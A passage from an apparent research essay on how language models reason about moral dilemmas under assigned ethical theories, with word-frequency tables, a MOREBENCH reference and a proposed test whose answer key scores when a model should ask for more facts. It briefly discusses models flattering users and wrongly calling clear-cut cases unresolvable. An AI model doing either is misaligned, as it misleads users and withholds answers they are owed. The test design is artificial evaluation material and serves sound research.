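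A model can also make the opposite mistake and call a clear-cut case impossible to resolve. Instead of training the original model, the researchers gave it four worked examples. They then tested it on 587 cases where there is a consensus about the right answer. With examples chosen to discourage flattery and indecision, it called 32 of the cases impossible to resolve, compared with 5 when it had no examples. With randomly chosen examples, it called 103 impossible to resolve. Counting how often a model declines to give a verdict is therefore not enough to show whether it declines in the right cases.

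### Does the assigned theory make a difference?

This experiment presented each dilemma with five instructions, each telling the model to argue from one approach: Kantian, utilitarian, virtue-based, care-based or social-contract ethics. It might therefore seem to bear directly on the contrast between Kantians and consequentialists. The researchers then compared the wording of the model's answers on its first and second pass through the dilemmas.

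| Change in frequency | Kantian | Utilitarian | Virtue | Care | Social contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "can", "may", "might" | −13% | +26% | +22% | +27% | +12% |
| "must", "should" | +24% | +34% | +36% | +49% | +39% |

The Kantian answers differed most from the rest. Words that express possibility became rarer in them and more common in the others, which could suggest that a model arguing as a Kantian gives more direct answers. But "must" and "should" increased least under the Kantian instruction, which suggests the opposite. The assigned theory accounted for at most 15% of the variation in how the wording changed.

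Counts of such words don't show whether a model asked for a fact. The model also had little reason to ask, since a logic program had checked that no action in the dilemmas could fulfil both conflicting duties. Its task was to argue for a way to resolve the conflict, not to look for gaps in the description.

None of these studies compares how often people or models request information under different moral theories, but some of the materials for such a comparison exist. A section of *MOREBENCH* contains 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories, including Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. The benchmark currently uses them to test whether a model can reason in accordance with the assigned theory. The experts who wrote its criteria reasoned strictly within that theory, so they could also have listed the facts the theory would need.

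### A test with an answer key

A small version of the missing experiment would be easy to run with the three toy theories. T1 bans lying, T2 is act utilitarianism, and T3 permits a lie that has the best consequences and doesn't hide a mistake. Each participant or model would get one theory and one of the five descriptions of the doctor's statement that differ only in wording, and could answer "permitted", "forbidden" or "I need to know the following". We already know which verdicts each description settles and which facts are missing.

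Five descriptions and three theories make 15 combinations. The description gives enough facts to settle the verdict in 6 of them but not in the other 9. A model that always gives a verdict would therefore be wrong to do so in 9 cases, and one that always asks for more facts would ask unnecessarily in 6. A model can also ask for an irrelevant fact. For example, T2 ignores whether the doctor believed the statement, so a model applying T2 has no reason to ask about it.

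The comparison between theories needs some care, because even a perfect reasoner would ask more often under some theories than others:

| Descriptions in the test | Correct requests under T1 | Correct requests under T2 | Correct requests under T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all five | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| only the three without the word "lies" | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Across all five descriptions, the utilitarian has to ask for more information twice as often as the opponent of lying. The difference disappears if we leave out the two descriptions that contain the word "lies". An experimenter who only counted questions might conclude that rule-followers answer more directly, when the difference came from the choice of verbs in the descriptions. The right measure is how far each respondent's number of requests departs from the correct number for the theory they are applying.

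The test should also include some fully described cases of ties and conflicts of duty, where any request for more information would be a mistake. Extending the test to Kant's universal-law procedure would be harder, because whoever writes the answer key would first have to decide which facts belong in the doctor's maxim and how families would respond if every doctor acted on it.
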